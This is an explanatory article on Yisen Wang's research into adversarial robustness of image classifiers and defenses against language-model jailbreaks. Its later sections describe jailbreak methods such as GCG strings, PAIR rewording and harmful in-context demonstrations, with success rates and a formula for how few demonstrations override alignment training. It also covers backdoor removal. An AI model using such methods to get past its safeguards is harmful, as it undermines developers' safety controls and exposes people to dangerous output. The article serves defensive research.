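# Yisen Wang's research on adversarial robustness and defenses against language-model jailbreaks

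## Who is Yisen Wang, and what problems does the research address?

Yisen Wang (王奕森) is a machine-learning researcher at Peking University who studies models that fail on inputs chosen to make them fail. Wang's earlier papers, from 2018 on, are mostly about image classifiers. Since 2023, a growing share have been about large language models. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but users can often get them to answer anyway. Almost all of the papers have several authors, and on many of them Wang is the corresponding author and a student or colleague is the first author.

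Wang finished a doctorate in computer science at Tsinghua University in 2018. On a laboratory homepage, Wang mentions research visits to Georgia Tech, hosted by Le Song and Hongyuan Zha, and to the University of Melbourne, hosted by James Bailey. Wang then became an assistant professor at Peking University and a member of its ZERO Lab, which Zhouchen Lin leads. The Melbourne connection lasted. Of the seven representative papers listed on Wang's faculty page (Peking University, 2020), six were written with both Bailey and Xingjun Ma, a Melbourne graduate now at Fudan University. Dongxian Wu led several of the image papers, and the main language-model papers came from work with Yifei Wang, Zeming Wei and Yichuan Mo. According to the biography attached to a December 2025 lecture, Wang (2025), *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Self-Supervised Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, Wang has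 over 50 papers at leading venues and over 13,000 citations.

Wang gave a short talk on AI safety at a December 2025 workshop, which the research nonprofit FAR.AI describes in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025). Wang presented a single technical result about reasoning models, so readers have to infer Wang's views on wider questions from the papers.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

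An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In an example from 冀's Zhejiang University lecture slides, *专题2:人工智能安全* ("Topic 2: AI security"), small changes to the pattern on a stop sign lead a self-driving car's software to read it as a green light, and the car drives on. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, which Wang co-wrote, note that the changes can be too small for people to see. They also note that adversarial examples transfer across models, so an attacker can build one on their own model and use it against somebody else's.

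"Slightly" needs a definition, since an attacker with no limit could replace the stop sign with a picture of a green light. Researchers usually cap the change to each pixel at ε. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, a common cap is 8/255, which lets each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Any figure for robust accuracy (the share of test images a model still classifies correctly under attack) therefore holds only for the ε and the attack used in the test.

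The standard defense is adversarial training, which means training the model on the worst altered inputs that can be found for it at each step. As a formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label, δ the alteration, f the network with weights θ, and L the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted alteration that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the defender's problem of choosing weights that keep even that loss low on average. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the training program changes the alteration in a few steps, each in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and trims it back to the permitted size after each step. This makes training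 take several times more computation. It also leaves a lot of room to improve how the alterations are chosen and how they are used, and Wang's best-known image papers, including MART and Adversarial Weight Perturbation, address these questions.

Progress on adversarial robustness was slow. In June 2021 Wang organised and hosted an online session on robust machine learning for a Chinese seminar series. According to the panel questions in VALSE's *鲁棒机器学习方法与进展* (2021) ("Methods and progress in robust machine learning"), robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 60%, and new papers were adding about one percentage point each. The questions also included whether adversarial training had reached a bottleneck and whether anyone in industry had seen a real adversarial attack.

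Many defenses that looked better than adversarial training turned out not to work. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses from a single 2018 conference and found that seven relied on hiding the gradient, the signal that tells an attacker which way to change the input. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a defense can hide the gradient by including a step with no usable gradient, randomising the network or its input, or chaining so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. These methods make the usual search miss adversarial examples without removing them, and an attacker who knows about the trick can search for them differently. Because passing only older attacks is weak evidence that a defense works, researchers in the field insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed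 with knowledge of the defense they face.

### Alignment training and jailbreaks

After pretraining, a language model will continue any text it is given. Alignment training then makes the model helpful and teaches it to refuse harmful requests, typically by rewarding responses that people prefer. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets such a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. Automated optimization produces some jailbreaks, and others exploit gaps in the training, for instance by using a language in which the model saw few refusals.

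The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers under a given attack. A lower rate is safer. The measure is less objective than robust accuracy because it depends on a judgment about what counts as an answer. A simple method searches each response for stock refusal phrases and counts any response without one as a success, even if it is nonsense. Most recent work uses a second language model as the judge, but that model also makes mistakes.

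Wang's work on language models also draws on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. For example, a model shown three English words with their French translations will translate a fourth. Examples in a prompt can also make a model more likely to comply with a request or to refuse it. In-Context Defense, a method from Wang's group, uses them to make refusal more likely.

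In both the image and language problems, training instils a behavior that holds on ordinary inputs but breaks on deliberately chosen ones. Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the 2018 study of failed defenses, draws this parallel in remarks reproduced by Willison (2024). Carlini argues that a model can easily look aligned by refusing the obvious question, but there are endless ways to rephrase that question. He adds that researchers struggled to find working defenses even for image classification, where the objective was simply to keep the original label.

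The language case is, if anything, harder to define. Pixels vary almost continuously, so an attacker or a trainer can follow the gradient in small steps, whereas text changes one discrete token at a time. There is also no agreed ε for text, and a jailbreak may run to several pages and look nothing like the original request. The correct answer for an altered stop sign is still "stop sign", but whether a response is harmful depends on what it means and sometimes on who is asking. The inner maximum in the formula above therefore has no clear counterpart for language, because nobody can write down the set of prompts over which to take the worst case. A low attack success rate measures performance only against the attacks somebody tried.

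According to *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute said at the workshop where Wang spoke that every frontier model could still be jailbroken, although the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours for some models over six months.

### Work on detection, noisy labels, data protection and backdoors

In November 2020 Wang gave a lecture that connected several research interests. Its abstract, in *自动化•自慧讲堂(2020年第9期)* (2020), a lecture series at Nanjing University of Information Science and Technology, starts from machine learning's reliance on large amounts of clean, well-labelled data. Real data are often imperfect or corrupted. In this framing, wrong labels and adversarial examples are two versions of one problem, and Wang approaches both through robust optimization, which means optimizing for bad cases as well as typical ones.

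The 2018 paper with Ma tried to detect adversarial examples instead of resisting them. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), as *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* defines it, measures how the region around a point fills with neighbours, judging by the distances to them. The estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)}\Big)^{-1}$$

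where r_i is the distance from x to its i-th nearest neighbour and r_k the distance to the farthest of the k neighbours. If nearly all the neighbours sit close to the outer edge, the logarithms are close to zero and the estimate is high. Adversarial examples tended to score higher than ordinary images, and a simple classifier over the scores from each layer of the network could tell them apart.

Within months, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) reported two failures of the LID detector in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces of Adversarial Examples*. The detector's performance depended heavily on how confident the classifier was in its wrong answer, and it was ineffective on adversarial examples made with a different network. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, who had included it among the nine defenses they examined, also found that it missed high-confidence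 examples. This is worse than failing against an adaptive attack, because these attackers did not need to know that the detector existed.

*Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019), by Wang, Ma and colleagues, addresses training on data with wrong labels. Standard training uses cross entropy, a loss that grows without limit as the model gives the stated label a lower probability, so a wrong label can have a large effect on training. Wang, Ma and colleagues found that networks trained this way memorise wrong labels in easy classes while learning too little about hard ones. They added a second, bounded term that swaps the roles of label and prediction. The bound limits the damage a single wrong label can do, and accuracy on noisy data improved.

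In *Skip Connections Matter* (2020), Wu, Wang and colleagues found that skip connections make it easier to produce adversarial examples that transfer to other models. Skip connections are shortcuts that carry a signal past some of a network's layers, and they made very deep networks practical to train. Wang also co-wrote papers on adversarial patterns that look like natural camouflage on physical objects, and on medical-image classifiers, which were easier to fool than classifiers of ordinary images, although the attacks on them were also easier to detect.

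*Unlearnable Examples* (2021), by Huang, Ma and colleagues including Wang, presents a way to protect people who post photographs online and may not want companies to train on them. The method adds a faint pattern that makes each image so easy to fit that a network learns the pattern and almost nothing about the content. Networks trained on such images did badly on clean ones. Fu and colleagues found in *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) that adversarial training, the standard defense for models, undoes much of this protection. It teaches a network to disregard small changes to pixels, including the protective pattern, and anyone willing to run the extra computation can use it.

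A backdoor is a hidden trigger that an attacker plants during training. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears and then does what the attacker wants. *多模态大模型安全研究进展*, a Chinese survey of multimodal model security by 郭, 余 and colleagues, lists backdoors, adversarial examples and jailbreaks as separate risks. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021), Wu and Wang observed that a backdoored network is unusually prone to predict the attacker's chosen label when its neurons are perturbed. They removed the backdoor by pruning the most sensitive neurons, with little loss of accuracy and using as little as 1% of the clean training data.

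A separate line of work, on the theory of self-supervised learning, tries to explain when and why models learn useful representations from unlabelled data.

### Hidden safety in reasoning models

The result Wang presented at the San Diego workshop also involves pruning. Developers often train a general language model further to make it good at one thing, such as long mathematical reasoning, and its safety tends to drop. Presenting *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs* there, Wang (2025) said that "post-training does not erase safety, it masks it".

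*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026), with Wang as corresponding author, provides the evidence. The team ranked the weights of two reasoning models by how much each contributed on reasoning problems and on safety data, then deleted those that were important only for reasoning. The rate of harmful answers fell clearly, whereas deleting 20% of neurons at random changed nothing. Their method, SafeReAct, trains small add-on modules to make the full model's activations on harmful prompts resemble those of the pruned copy, while a second term in the training objective keeps its activations on reasoning problems close to what they were. On an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, the harmful rate on the JailbreakBench list of requests fell from 33% to 0%, and accuracy on school mathematics problems fell only from 88% to 87%. On a medical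 model, the harmful rate fell from 66% to 6%, and accuracy on medical questions fell three points.

The repair seems to work, though some of the numbers probably overstate its effect. Li and colleagues used JailbreakBench results to choose how much to prune, and they built their safety data from AdvBench, another of their test sets. Rates of harmful output also fell on a third test, XSTest, which they did not use for either purpose. They report no test against an attacker who knows about the add-on modules.

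The explanation is less well supported than the repair. Li and colleagues themselves describe the R1-distilled series, which includes both pruned models, as not trained on aligned models. If so, it is unclear whose "original" safety mechanism the pruning uncovered. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) describes training the same kind of small add-on on plain refusals, without searching for a hidden mechanism. This made reasoning models about as safe as full retraining did and kept most of their reasoning ability. The success of SafeReAct is therefore only modest evidence that a hidden mechanism was there.

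## How did Wang and co-authors improve adversarial training for image classifiers?

From 2019 on, Wang and co-authors published a series of papers on adversarial training, keeping the basic procedure and changing one part of it at a time. Up to 2020 they mostly proposed better training methods, and in 2023 and 2025 they mostly tried to explain why training goes wrong in its later stages.

Many of the reported gains come from tests with the same kind of attack used in training, projected gradient descent (PGD), which is the usual stepwise search for alterations to an image. PGD-20 means twenty steps. AutoAttack, a stricter test from 2020, runs four attacks with no settings to tune, and an image counts as correctly classified only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. Robust accuracy is lower under AutoAttack, and MART, one of Wang's best-known methods, scores below plain adversarial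 training. All figures here are for CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 unless stated otherwise.

### How strong should the training attacks be?

Adversarial training depends on how well the program solves the attacker's problem at each step. The loss is a poor guide to this, because its highest reachable value differs a lot from image to image. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a better measure, the First-Order Stationary Condition (FOSC). For a clean image x⁰ and the altered image xᵏ after k steps, it is

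$$c(x^k)=\max_{\|x-x^0\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\langle x-x^k,\nabla_x L(x^k)\big\rangle=\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x^k)\|_1-\big\langle x^k-x^0,\nabla_x L(x^k)\big\rangle$$

FOSC is the further rise in loss that the gradient predicts from the best move still available within the limit. For an image with two pixels, a limit of 8 and a gradient of (3, −1), the best alteration is (+8, −8), with a predicted gain of 8 × 3 + 8 × 1 = 32. An attack that has reached (+8, −2) has a predicted gain of 24 + 2 = 26, so its FOSC is 32 − 26 = 6.

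A value of zero means that the attack cannot raise the loss further by following the gradient. Either the gradient is zero, or the attack has already moved every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. The attack may still have missed the worst alteration, since the loss may be higher elsewhere within the limit. FOSC also shrinks with the gradient, so it could be near zero for a network that masks its gradient, even if the attack has not raised the loss.

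Wang, Ma and colleagues tracked FOSC while training a small network and found that the attack reached low values easily in the early epochs (passes through the training data) and less easily later. They suspected that the network was overfitting to strong attacks before it had learned much. To test this, they used a weak one-step attack for the first 20 epochs and PGD after that, and the final network was more robust.

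Their full method sets a target FOSC for each epoch, which starts at 0.5 and falls linearly to zero at epoch 100 of 120. The program stops altering an image once its FOSC reaches the target, so training begins with attacks that are cut short and ends with attacks that run all ten steps. On a WideResNet, a widened version of a standard image network, robust accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 45.8% to 48.7%. Under C&W, an attack that tries to push the highest-scoring wrong class above the right one, it rose only from 46.8% to 47.3%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 87.3% to 85.0%.

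It is not clear why weak attacks help early on. Wang, Ma and colleagues conjecture that very hard examples make the network learn overly complex features too soon. They also prove a convergence theorem, but its error bound grows with FOSC, so the theorem alone would imply using precise attacks from the first epoch.

*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), which Yisen Wang co-authored, lists the schedule among several methods that move from weaker to stronger attacks, and cites a finding that such methods are "hardly useful" under AutoAttack. FOSC was still in use as a diagnostic in 2024, when *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* used it to study networks that are less robust than PGD suggests. The paper links FOSC values above zero to a rugged loss surface on which the attack's successive steps are not aligned.

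### Do all training images matter equally?

Strictly speaking, an adversarial example starts from an image that the network classifies correctly. Standard adversarial training, however, alters all training images in the same way, including those the network gets wrong even when they are clean. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, asked whether misclassified and correctly classified images affect robustness differently.

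Wang and co-authors trained a small network, collected the 13% of training images it misclassified, and drew an equally large group from those it classified correctly. They then retrained the network several times, treating one group differently each time. Leaving the misclassified images unaltered sharply reduced robustness, whereas doing the same to the correctly classified group had only a slight effect. Using a weak one-step attack on the misclassified images made almost no difference. Robustness improved when the loss on those images included an extra term penalising the network for giving different predictions on the clean and altered versions.

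Their method, Misclassification Aware Adversarial Training (MART), builds this into the loss for every image:

$$\ell = \underbrace{-\log p_y(x')-\log\big(1-\max_{k\ne y}p_k(x')\big)}_{\text{boosted cross entropy}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)$$

Here x is the clean image, x′ the altered one, and p_k the probability the network gives to class k, with y the true class. The first logarithm is ordinary cross entropy. The second penalises the probability given to the most likely wrong class. If the true class gets 0.5 and one wrong class gets 0.4, the second term adds 0.51 to the loss. If the remaining 0.5 is spread evenly over nine wrong classes, it adds only 0.06.

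The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the prediction on the altered image has moved from the prediction on the clean one. MART multiplies it by one minus the network's confidence in the true class on the clean image. An image with a clean confidence of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.1, and one with 0.2 gets 0.8, so the same shift in prediction adds eight times as much to the loss for the second image. The smooth weight also avoids a hard cut between "right" and "wrong", which the program could not optimise directly. The constant λ, set to 5 in the main tests, scales the whole term.

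The main competing method was TRADES, which trains on clean images and applies a similar consistency penalty equally to all of them. On a large WideResNet under PGD-20, plain adversarial training reached 52.7% accuracy at its best point, TRADES 56.4% and MART 58.6%. To check whether hidden gradients were making the model look robust, Wang, Zou and colleagues also tried an attack that uses no gradients. It did no better than PGD, which they took as a sign that the robustness was real.

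Later that year, *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu, Xia and Wang, 2020) reported a comparison much less favourable to MART. Plain adversarial training reached 56.1% under PGD-20 in that paper, so better training settings alone had probably closed more than half of the gap. MART still led by 2.5 points under PGD-20, but by only 0.4 under C&W, and it trailed by 1.5 under AutoAttack. Much of MART's apparent benefit was therefore resistance to one kind of search. The finding about misclassified images may still be correct, but the experiments behind it also used PGD-20.

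Training settings were a problem across this literature. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, by Pang and colleagues, notes that plain adversarial training, stopped at the right moment, could match almost all the improvements proposed until then, including TRADES. It also found that well-known papers had used different values for basic settings, such as the penalty on large weights, which makes their published results hard to compare.

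### Why does robustness fail to carry over to test data?

After 200 epochs of adversarial training, a mid-sized network in the study by Wu, Xia and Wang had a robust accuracy of 84% on its training images but only 43% on test images. In ordinary training, the gap between training and test accuracy is under ten points.

Wu, Xia and Wang looked for the cause of the gap in the network's weights. They moved the weights a short way in a random direction, generated new adversarial examples for the shifted network, and measured how much the loss rose. The loss surface around the weights is flat if the loss barely changes and sharp if it rises a lot. Earlier researchers had found no clear link between flatness and the gap because they reused adversarial examples made for the unshifted network, which understates the loss. With new examples, the surface stayed flat while the gap was small and grew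 sharper as the gap widened. Training methods with smaller gaps also had flatter surfaces.

Adversarial Weight Perturbation (AWP) trains for flatness directly by adding a second attack, this time on the weights:

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|w_l\|}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_{w+v}(x_i'),y_i\big)$$

Here w stands for the weights and v for the change to them, and the limit applies to each layer l separately. With γ = 0.005, the change to a layer can be at most half a percent of the layer's size. At each training step, the program

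1. alters the images in the batch with PGD;
2. moves the weights one step in the direction that raises the loss over the whole batch;
3. computes the training update at these shifted weights;
4. undoes the shift and applies the update to the original weights.

The image attack finds a separate worst case for each picture, while the weight attack finds one for the whole batch. The weight attack adds about 8% to training time. Random changes to the weights had to be about 200 times larger to flatten the surface as much, and at that size they damaged training.

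The theoretical argument uses a known type of bound on test error, the sum of the training error, a measure of sharpness and a term that depends on the amount of data. AWP reduces the sharpness term. Flatness alone is not enough, however, since early stopping gave the flattest surface of all the methods compared but not the best test robustness, because the network had not yet fitted the training data well.

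Adding AWP to three existing methods on a large WideResNet gave these robust accuracies:

| Training method | PGD-20, without AWP | PGD-20, with AWP | AutoAttack, without AWP | AutoAttack, with AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 56.10% | 58.14% | 52.60% | 54.04% |
| TRADES | 56.33% | 59.27% | 53.08% | 56.17% |
| MART | 58.56% | 60.68% | 51.10% | 54.23% |

Unlike MART's lead, AWP's gains hold under AutoAttack. The gain from adding AWP to TRADES is slightly larger under AutoAttack than under PGD-20. This makes AWP the best supported of the three methods from 2019 and 2020.

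Researchers disagree somewhat about how AWP works. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes its benefit mainly to suppressing robust overfitting, the fall in robust accuracy on test data late in training, and reports that large weight changes make the network less robust. The original results largely fit the overfitting explanation. On a smaller network, AWP raised robust accuracy from 44.4% to 54.7% at the end of training, but only from 52.8% to 55.4% at the best point during training. Wu, Xia and Wang also warned against "overoptimism about AI safety", since their method's robustness holds only for known types of attack.

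### What causes robust overfitting?

AWP reduces robust overfitting, but it doesn't explain why this overfitting happens in adversarial training when it hardly happens in ordinary training. Wang's group has since published two explanations.

Wang, Li and colleagues treat adversarial training as a game between a trainer that adjusts the weights and an attacker that alters the images. They argue that robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images falls as training continues, begins when a routine cut in the learning rate (the size of each weight update) gives the trainer too much power. Developers normally cut the rate by a factor of ten partway through training. In the group's experiments, robust accuracy on test images began to fall whenever they made this cut and did not fall without it. The group later used the same back-and-forth between attack and defence to optimise defensive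 prompts for language models.

Their explanation relies on non-robust features, which are faint patterns that help a network classify images but that a small alteration can add or remove. Suppose an attacker adds a faint dog pattern to a training picture of a cat so that the network classifies it as a dog. Before the learning rate is cut, the network cannot memorise such cases. Of the altered images it misclassified at epoch 60, it later got fewer than 25% right if the learning rate stayed constant, but most of them right after a cut. To get them right, it has learned to associate the faint dog pattern with the label "cat". This false association hurts at test time, because an attacker can now make the network classify a real dog as a cat by strengthening a pattern already in the picture.

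This implies that if the attacker often turned cats into dogs in training before the cut, the network should more often mistake dogs for cats on attacked test images afterwards. Wang, Li and colleagues found this reversed correlation across pairs of classes. It grew after the cut and stayed close to zero without one.

They then tried to restore the balance with ReBAT, a method that cuts the learning rate less sharply and keeps the network's predictions close to those made with a running average of its past weights. On a mid-sized network under AutoAttack, the accuracy of plain adversarial training fell from 47.5% at its best to 42.3% at the end, and that of AWP fell from 50.1% to 49.9%. ReBAT had 51.1% at its best and 51.2% at the end. The overfitting was gone, but ReBAT's best result was only about one point above AWP's.

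In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) attribute the problem to features that the network stops using. Some features belong to several classes. Wheels, for example, suggest both "car" and "truck". They help to rule out cats and frogs, but they also raise the score for "truck" on a picture of a car, and under the standard training label, any probability for "truck" counts as an error. Early in training, when the loss is high, wheels help more than they hurt. Once the loss is low, the easiest way to reduce it further is to ignore wheels and rely on something only cars have, such as the shape of the roof.

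To measure how much classes shared features, Wei, Guo and Wang recorded how much each internal feature contributed to each class's score on attacked images. They then computed the cosine similarity of these contributions between classes and added up the positive values. The total was 16.7 at epoch 10, 25.6 when the network was most robust and 9.0 at the end of training. They also proved, in a simplified model with three classes, that training against large enough alterations reduces the weight on shared features to zero, even though a positive weight would make the classifier more robust.

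If this explanation is right, softer labels, which allow some probability for "truck" on a picture of a car, should reduce overfitting, and they do. When the labels came from a teacher network, the use of shared features hardly changed between the best point in training and the end. But Wang, Li and colleagues can also explain this, since softer labels weaken the pressure to memorise false associations.

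Both explanations also have to account for why robust overfitting gets worse as the training attack gets stronger, up to a limit of about 10/255, and then eases. In the game account, a very strong attacker produces patterns that even the strengthened trainer cannot memorise. In the shared-feature account, the network never learns many shared features under such attacks, so it has few to lose. This fits the measurements, in which the peak total falls from 25.6 at 8/255 to 17.5 at 16/255.

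The two accounts differ mainly in that the network picks up false associations in the game account and drops useful features in the shared-feature account. Both could happen at once, since a lower learning rate may let the loss fall far enough that shared features hinder further reduction. The evidence for the game account is stronger, because Wang, Li and colleagues could switch overfitting on and off by changing the learning rate. The evidence for the shared-feature account is mostly an imperfect correlation: the network used fewer shared features at the end of training than at epoch 10 (9.0 against 16.7) but was more robust (42.5% against 36.9%). Tracking shared features during training at a constant learning rate would help to distinguish the accounts.

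### Fairness between classes and other work

Average robust accuracy can hide large differences between classes. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) found that adversarial training raised errors on clean pictures of cats and dogs much more than on cars and ships, and also protected cats and dogs less from attack. In *CFA* (2023), Wei, Wang and colleagues responded by choosing training settings separately for each class, including the size of the permitted alteration. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024) reports better accuracy than CFA on the worst class. In its tests on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, a CFA network averaged 24.6% accuracy under attack but only 2% on its worst class.

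Wang also co-wrote papers on which network architectures are most robust, on suppressing the internal channels that adversarial examples activate, and on an energy-based view of why adversarially trained classifiers can generate images.

### How robust are image classifiers now?

As of April 2026, the best robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, was 73.71%. The leading model, from the 2024 paper *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, is a very large WideResNet trained with 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the number of images in CIFAR-10's training set.

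Most of the progress since AWP has come from data and scale. The benefit of extra data was already visible in 2020, when Wu, Xia and Wang tested RST, which applies the TRADES loss to additional unlabelled images. RST reached 59.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 53.1% for TRADES without the extra images, and adding AWP raised it by only another half point. Researchers then used synthetic images, so they were no longer limited to the images they could collect, and larger networks could make use of the additional data. Without extra data, the best ReBAT variant on a large WideResNet reached 55.8% in 2023.

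Even AutoAttack can overstate robustness. MeanSparse, a method that modifies the leading network after training, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack that works around the modification reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified network's score. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists the higher figure as the top result.

Making a classifier robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary ones. The ten most robust averaged 93.7% accuracy on unaltered images, while the best ordinary model reached 99.5%. Some of that gap reflects differences in architecture, but when Bunzel matched robust models with ordinary ones of the same or similar design, the robust models were still 7.6 points less accurate on average.

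## Can a few examples in the prompt protect a model, and what does that say about alignment training?

In-Context Defense (ICD) changes only the prompt, whereas adversarial training and its refinements change a network's weights. A developer places one or more demonstrations of refusal before the user's message, and the model tends to follow their example. In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed ICD and a theory of why it should work. They also found that a handful of harmful demonstrations has the reverse effect, making aligned models much more likely to answer harmful requests. The theory covers both effects, and it matters more than the defense for judging how fragile alignment training is.

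### How well does In-Context Defense work?

To use ICD, a developer

1. chooses one or more harmful requests, which need not resemble anything an attacker will ask;
2. pairs each request with a refusal;
3. puts the pairs in the prompt as if they were earlier turns of the conversation;
4. adds the user's message at the end and lets the model respond as usual.

In *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested ICD with a single example, a request for a bomb-making tutorial followed by a short refusal. ICD needs no training and no access to the weights, so it also works on models that a developer can reach only through a paid interface.

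The 2023 results depend heavily on the attack. GCG uses gradients to search for a string of characters that makes a model agree to a harmful request. On Vicuna, an early open chat model that is fairly easy to jailbreak, ICD with one or two example refusals cut the success rate of transferred GCG attacks from 60% to 4%. Against PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewording the request, ICD lowered the rate only from 59% to 48%. Against adaptive attacks, the rate fell from 95% to 75%.

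GCG strings are often brittle, so a string tuned to one prompt may stop working when other text appears in front of it. Some of the fall to 4% probably reflects this rather than a stronger tendency to refuse.

Two teams outside Wang's group tested ICD alongside their own defenses. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that fill a long prompt with harmful demonstrations. In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) studied shorter prompts of the same kind on models that take both text and images.

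| Test | Model | Attack | Success without ICD | Success with ICD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei, Wang and colleagues | Vicuna | Transferred GCG | 60% | 4% |
| Wei, Wang and colleagues | Vicuna | PAIR | 59% | 48% |
| Wei, Wang and colleagues | Vicuna | Adaptive | 95% | 75% |
| Mo and colleagues | Vicuna | GCG | 92% | 12% |
| Mo and colleagues | Vicuna | PAIR | 79% | 28% |
| Mo and colleagues | GPT-4 | PAIR | 34% | 7% |
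| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 32 harmful demonstrations | 63.5% | 55.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o | 32 harmful demonstrations | 10.2% | 9.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | Harmful demonstrations (text) | 53.1% | 41.0% |

ICD did much worse in outside tests than in the group's own, although the outside teams mostly used attacks that work through the context, probably the hardest kind for it. It also did little against attacks that escalate gradually over a conversation, reducing the success rate of one such attack on Llama-3.1-8B from 77% to 66%. The 2023 and 2024 figures for PAIR on Vicuna are far apart even though they come from overlapping teams, so a single number for ICD's effect doesn't mean much without the details of the test.

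### Why might a few demonstrations be enough?

Wei, Wang and colleagues treat an aligned model as a mixture of two components:

$$P=\lambda P_H+(1-\lambda)P_S$$

P_H gives harmful responses, P_S gives safe ones, and λ is the weight on the harmful component. Alignment training makes λ small. The demonstrations in a prompt are evidence about which component the text comes from. A refusal is more likely to have come from P_S, so including one in the prompt should make the model put more weight on P_S when it responds.

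The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- Both components give the same probability to the requests, so only the responses count as evidence.
- Demonstrations don't change how either component behaves. They only shift the balance between them.
- The components are distinguishable by a margin Δ. On average, the logarithm of a safe response's probability is at least Δ higher under P_S than under P_H, and the reverse holds for a harmful response.

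Each safe demonstration then divides the odds of the harmful component by about e^Δ. To bring the model within ε of the behavior of the purely safe component, it is enough to have

$$k\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 2+\ln\frac{1}{1-\lambda}+\ln\frac1\varepsilon}{\Delta}$$

safe demonstrations. For harmful demonstrations that push the model towards P_H, the middle term becomes ln(1/λ), and the rest stays the same.

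Suppose Δ = 2, ε = 0.05 and λ = 0.01. The formula gives (0.69 + 0.01 + 3.00)/2 = 1.85 for safe demonstrations, so two suffice. It gives (0.69 + 4.61 + 3.00)/2 = 4.15 for harmful ones, so five suffice. If better training makes the model ten times safer, with λ = 0.001, the result for harmful demonstrations rises to 5.30, and an attacker needs six instead of five.

Bayes' rule gives the exact weight on the harmful component at each step:

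| Harmful demonstrations | Weight if λ = 0.01 | Weight if λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 7% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 36% | 5% |
| 3 | 80% | 29% |
| 4 | 97% | 75% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 96% |

The second column is roughly the first column moved down by one row, so when a model is ten times safer on ordinary prompts, the attacker needs about one more demonstration.

The half of the theorem about safe demonstrations is less informative than it looks. With λ = 0.01, the model is already within 0.05 of the safe component without any demonstrations, so it is trivially true that two are enough. ICD is useful only when something else in the prompt has already raised the odds of a harmful response, as a jailbreak does. But the theorem covers only jailbreaks made of demonstrations, and Wei, Wang and colleagues tested the defense mostly on GCG strings and reworded requests.

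### Does this mean that alignment training is fragile?

In the abstract of the journal version, published in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*, Wei, Wang and Li (2026) conclude that "minimal in-context demonstrations can efficiently alter safety alignment". They also say the defense offers "robust safeguards for real-world deployment", which is hard to reconcile with a 75% success rate for adaptive attacks.

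The formula supports a stronger inference than the one they draw. Alignment training enters it only through ln(1/λ), which grows very slowly as λ shrinks. With Δ = 2, forcing attackers to use 32 demonstrations would require reducing λ to about 10⁻²⁶. No developer could verify so small a value by testing, let alone reach it by training on more refusals. On this view, a model can refuse almost every harmful request in ordinary use and still be easy to jailbreak with demonstrations, because training has made the harmful behavior rare without removing it.

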